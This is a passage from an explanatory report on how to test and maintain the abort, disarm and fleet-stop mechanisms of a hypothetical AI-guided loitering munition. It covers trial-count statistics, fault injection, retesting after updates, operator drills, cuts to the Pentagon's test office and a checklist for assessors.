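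For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, one channel can be a separate termination system with its own radio link, and the other can be a termination command sent over the normal control link. The separate system has priority, and the control link must not be able to override it.

The standard also allows different rules for different triggers. When a safety officer sends the termination command, one working receiver out of two is enough to end the flight. Developers can also set the receivers to terminate the flight automatically when they lose the radio signal, and can connect them so that this happens only when both have lost it. The same arrangement would suit a weapon, because a deliberate command is better evidence of danger than a lost signal.

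If a needless termination would endanger nobody, the standard allows designs in which a single failure could cause one, provided that the developer formally accepts the risk of losing the mission. Ranges can allow this because no enemy is attacking. The 2025 edition also added protection against static charge for vehicles that fly where it builds up. Static charge is the suspected cause of the Kairos loss nine months later.

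The 0.999 figure covers whether the equipment carries out a stop command, but not whether anyone sends the command in time. Equipment that fails one time in 1,000 would raise the failure rate of the munition's remote abort only from 23.5% to 23.6%. The buyer can reasonably demand 0.999 for the switch that disables the firing circuit, since every stop that disarms the munition depends on it. Beyond that, the buyer would do better to spend money on the link, the operator's display and the monitor than on a second switch.

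The principle that no single failure may defeat the protection also carries over. For the munition, it would mean two different stops against each main danger:

| Danger | One stop | Another that works differently |
|---|---|---|
| One munition dives at the wrong target | The operator's abort | The on-board monitor |
| The whole fleet makes the same error | The command to all 40 | A limit on the number of munitions with permission to attack |
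| A munition lands unexploded | A timer that neutralises it | A fuze that can't fire once the battery is empty |

The operator would trigger only two of these six stops, the abort and the fleet command. The other four would work without a radio link at the moment of danger.

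## Testing the stop before and after deployment

The failure probabilities used to choose the munition's stops are assumptions until someone tests them. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how reliable the stop has to be.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a stop works with probability *R* each time, and the trials are independent. The chance that it works in all of *n* trials is $R^n$. A tester who wants to claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* needs enough trials that a stop no better than *R* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

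$$R^n\le 1-C$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln *R*, which is negative and therefore reverses the sign, gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For a reliability of 90% at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so the tester needs 29 trials. If one trial fails, the same claim needs a longer series:

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
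|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Adding trials after a failure until the result looks good overstates how confident the tester can be in the stop.

If every trial destroyed one of the hypothetical munitions, showing that the stop is 99% reliable would use up more than seven operations' worth of them, and showing 99.9% would use up about 75 operations' worth. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, the munitions would cost $15 million and $150 million respectively. A buyer who can spare 40 munitions can show about 93% reliability, and one who can spare ten can show only 74%.

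Only a self-destruct test has to destroy the munition. To test an abort, the tester can replace the warhead with a dummy and add a parachute. The dummy must weigh the same as the warhead, and the parachute must not change how the munition flies, or the measured turning time will be wrong.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A series of 299 successful aborts on clear afternoons shows 99% reliability only in those conditions. The trials may also not be independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the hills at a site decide whether the radio signal gets through. All 30 trials at a site then have the same result, so the tester has ten independent trials instead of 300.

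Some stops fail too often to be tested by requiring a series of trials with no failures. The munition's remote abort, including the operator and the jammed link, is assumed to fail in 23.5% of wrong attacks. The tester should measure this failure rate, using about 280 simulated wrong attacks for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points.

### Component tests, simulation and injected faults

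Testing parts separately is much cheaper. A technician can replace the detonator with a meter and operate the switch on the firing circuit once a minute, so 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. Testing only one switch would show how well that switch withstands repeated use but wouldn't reveal a bad batch, so the technician should test many switches from different batches.

Testing parts separately can overstate how reliable the whole stop is. If three parts must all work, and tests show 99% reliability for each at 95% confidence, their combined reliability is 0.99³, or about 97%, and the confidence that all three results are true may be as low as 85%. The parts can also fail together in ways that separate tests miss. For example, the radio and the operator's station may both pass, but the station may discard an abort during a handover. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical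 measures of modules, and even of whole systems, may not correlate directly with performance in operation.

Simulation can cover conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military AI, also calls for tests that mix real and simulated equipment. In such a test, a human operator at a real station could face 40 simulated munitions that all make the same mistake.

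But running a simulation more times does not test the assumptions built into it. If its designers assume that jamming interrupts the link for only one second at a time, 10,000 simulated dives will show almost no lost aborts, even if longer interruptions would block 15% of aborts. Improvements made in simulation also may not carry over to real conditions. For example, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's extra training for darkness helped in simulated darkness but hardly helped on real night photographs.

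In fault injection, testers cause a failure on purpose and watch what the stop does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a test interface through which they can alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override control algorithms. For the munition, useful injections would include:

- Force the classifier to label every vehicle as armoured with 99% confidence. The command to the whole fleet should still work.
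- Crash the flight program during a dive. The firing circuit should still accept a command to disarm.
- Disconnect the monitor. The munition should refuse to attack.
- Freeze the video. The display should warn the operator that the picture is old.

Forcing wrong labels also reduces the number of trials needed. At an error rate of 1%, testers would need about 10,000 ordinary attacks to see 100 wrong ones, but only 100 if they force a wrong label each time.

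Injected errors can make a stop look better than it is. An operator will spot a mislabelled tractor more easily if testers inject the error on a clear day than if the classifier makes it at dusk, when such mistakes are more likely. According to the guidebook, injected events may not capture the complexity of real surroundings. An enemy could also use the test interface to gain access to the weapon. If the developer removes the interface before delivery, the testers should repeat a few trials on the delivered version, because it differs slightly from the one they tested.

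The test range's own safety equipment can also make results misleading. The guidebook recommends emergency stop buttons for the test team and a monitor that can take over from the software under test, which allows bolder experiments. If that equipment intervenes first, the trial does not show whether the weapon's own stops would have worked. A test report should therefore state which stop ended each trial and whether the delivered weapon will have it.

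### Conditions the tests must include

| Condition | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Use scenes the developers have never had, such as snow, new camouflage or unusual farm machinery | The share of wrong attacks that each stop prevents, separately for each condition |
| Jamming | Block the link for a second, a minute and nine minutes, at different points in the flight | Whether the on-board stops work and whether a delayed command takes effect when contact returns |
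| Several weapons failing at once | Force the same wrong label on all 40 munitions, most of them simulated | The number of wrong attacks before the fleet stops |
| Tired operators | Insert a wrong target, unannounced, after hours of correct ones | All the times to notice and decide, including the longest |
| Late orders | Send aborts and disarming commands closer and closer to impact | The latest moment at which each still works reliably |

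The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent set of test data for unfamiliar inputs. The set shares no examples with the developers' data, the developers never see it, and it includes examples from outside the training distribution. It has to grow over time because, if testers show developers the pictures that the classifier got wrong, the developers can train on them, and those pictures are no longer a fair test.

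The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it may not cover a learned planner that chooses a weapon's route and tactics.

Testers need to run many trials of abort orders sent shortly before impact, because the point of no return varies with wind, speed and battery charge. Suppose all 50 aborts sent 6 seconds before impact work, but only 45 of the 50 sent 5 seconds before impact do. The operator's countdown should then end 6 seconds before impact, even though most munitions can still turn away at 5.

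The five conditions can also occur together. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and showing 90% reliability in every one takes 32 × 29 = 928 trials. Testers can instead choose six combinations that include every pairing of two conditions, but these may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Testers should therefore add the worst combinations by hand, such as a tired operator facing unfamiliar camouflage while the enemy jams the link.

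### What an update invalidates

A test result applies only to the version tested. As the manual points out, even retraining a classifier on unchanged data can produce a different model, because training involves chance.

An updated classifier can make fewer errors overall and still make new ones. Suppose the old classifier gets 100 of 10,000 test pictures wrong and the new one only 80, but 50 of those 80 are pictures that the old one got right. Neither the monitor nor the operators have ever had to catch those 50 errors. Testers can find them by running both versions on the same pictures and examining every picture that the two classify differently.

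How much evidence survives depends on what changed and how well the designer separated the parts:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Error rates, and the share of errors that the monitor and operators catch | Tests of the firing switch and the turning time |
| New radio software | Arrival times and behaviour under jamming | Tests of the classifier and monitor |
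| Heavier battery | Turning time and points of no return | Tests of the radio and firing switch |
| New display | Operators' times to notice and decide | Tests of the equipment on board |
| Same weapon in a new region | Results for the classifier, monitor and operators | Tests of the firing switch, if the temperature is similar |

A hardware stop that doesn't depend on the classifier needs less retesting, because the developer can retrain the model every month without repeating 2,995 trials of the switch.

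Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, any change after initial operational testing requires further testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive doesn't define these features, so a buyer should name every stop in the contract. Testers also have to identify new operating states and run additional tests on each new or revised state. A change in how the weapon can move between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

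The munition has five states (searching, diving, aborted, disarmed and flying to empty ground), so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible transitions between them. If an update adds a sixth state, "reacquiring", so that the munition can find a tank again after losing sight of it behind trees, the number of possible transitions rises to 30. If the software can now go from "aborted" to "reacquiring" and on to "diving", an abort no longer protects the tractor. A test of the abort command alone would still succeed, so it would not reveal the problem.

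A weapon's surroundings can change even if the weapon stays the same, so the directive requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data and the weapon's use. For the munition, new enemy camouflage or the start of the harvest should prompt a retest.

### Drills, logs and near misses

Because real errors are rare, operators have to practice in drills. The unit can insert wrong targets into simulated attacks without warning and record how many of those attacks the operator stops in time. At one such drill a week, operators need 29 weeks without a miss to show 90% reliability. Drills should also cover lifting a stop, losing the link and handing over to another operator.

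The unit can use logs to check whether the stop works as well in the field as in drills. For each attack, it needs the software version, the picture, the label and score, every alarm, the times at which a stop command left and arrived, and the state of the fuze afterwards. The munition usually destroys its own log, so it has to send the data while it flies. It can't do this when it is jammed, which is also when the remote abort fails. If the unit counts only attacks with complete logs, it will overestimate how often the abort works. It should count missing logs separately and look for the wrecks.

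A near miss is an event that could have ended in a wrong attack but didn't, such as an abort that arrived with half a second to spare. Under the assumed figures, the remote abort stops about 77 of 100 wrong attacks, so the unit could learn from about three near misses for every wrong attack it fails to stop. Operators will report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for a mistaken stop.

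Reports also have to reach everyone who uses the weapon. The Oerlikon gun's manufacturer, for example, had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure. The repository proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would help.

The buyer should agree on grounds for withdrawing the weapon before anyone is under pressure to keep using it. Reasonable grounds would be:

- A stop fails and nobody can explain why.
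- Two weapons fail in the same way.
- The weapon is running software whose stops nobody has retested.
- The unit is operating in conditions outside those tested.
- A stop fails more often than the contract allows.

The rule for withdrawing a weapon needs to specify a number of stop failures. A stop that is 99% reliable has only about a 2% chance of failing four or more times in 100 uses, so four failures are good evidence that it is less reliable than that. A single failure is enough for withdrawal if it could affect the whole fleet. Instead of grounding every weapon, the unit can go back to requiring human approval for the munitions' attacks, and a ship under threat may have to keep its gun running with tighter limits on its targets.

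### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the office that independently scrutinises such tests has shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes and others on its oversight list. It also directs much of the retesting after changes.

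In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and end its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, and Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) give these figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, later 45 |
| Of these, posts for land warfare | 19 | 4, later 5 |
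| Of these, posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5, later 9 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |

Some of the drop in the last row came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the cuts. But staff told GAO that they now oversee more programmes, often outside their own field, and that there are gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge whether a stop works under jamming.

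The office also oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service. Staff fear that the armed forces could use that route to avoid operational testing. The directive's test requirements apply on every route, but without the office's oversight, the armed force that wants the weapon judges its own tests.

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons. In a later speech, he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some merit, because a delayed weapon protects nobody until it arrives, and enemy countermeasures can make slow tests obsolete. The argument is weaker when applied to testing stops, because a faulty stop also endangers civilians who gain nothing from earlier delivery.

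GAO found a higher risk of undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Outsiders would now find it harder to discover such a case, because all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The letter puts the budget cut at almost 80%. It also cites a December 2025 GAO audit, which found that Pentagon test policies often leave out leading practices such as involving testers early. By the date of the letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations. Early involvement matters for stops because a test interface and good logs are hard to add to a finished weapon.

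Congress has resisted some of the cuts. ArcaMax described a spending agreement that provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office's, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

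### A checklist for assessors

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI systems, moves from a risk analysis to criteria, then to measures and an overall judgement. An assessor of stops can work in the same order, starting with the harms identified for the deployment. The assessor shouldn't average the answers to the questions below, because well-drilled operators can't make up for a stop that fails when the classifier fails.

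| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Sign that the stop exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in time? | Trials up to the point of no return, with the latest successful order | The contract says "timely" but gives no number of seconds |
| Is it reliable enough? | The numbers of trials and failures, the conditions, and a plan fixed beforehand | A percentage without a number of trials |
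| Does it work when the classifier is wrong? | Trials with forced wrong labels | The stop relies on the classifier's own score |
| Does something work without the link? | Trials with long jamming at different points in the flight | The only stop is a radio command |
| Can operators use it? | Times from ordinary operators late in a shift, with unannounced errors | A demonstration by an expert who knew what was coming |
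| Can it stop a shared error? | A trial in which the whole fleet errs and part of it is jammed | The operator has to stop the weapons one by one |
| Does the weapon end up safe? | The landing place and fuze condition of each stopped weapon | The test report ends when the operator presses the button |
| Does the evidence fit this weapon and place? | Matching version numbers, a list of retests, and a comparison of tested and expected conditions | The tests are older than the current software |
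| Does the unit keep it working? | Recent drill results and checks before launch | Operators have switched it off because of false alarms |
| Does anyone learn from failures? | Near-miss reports, a count of missing logs, and the changes that followed | Years of use without a single reported near miss |
| Can someone withdraw the weapon? | Written grounds and a named officer with the authority to act on them | The decision belongs to whoever most needs the weapon |
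| Who checked all this? | Testers from outside the programme, with access to the raw data | Only the manufacturer's summary is available |
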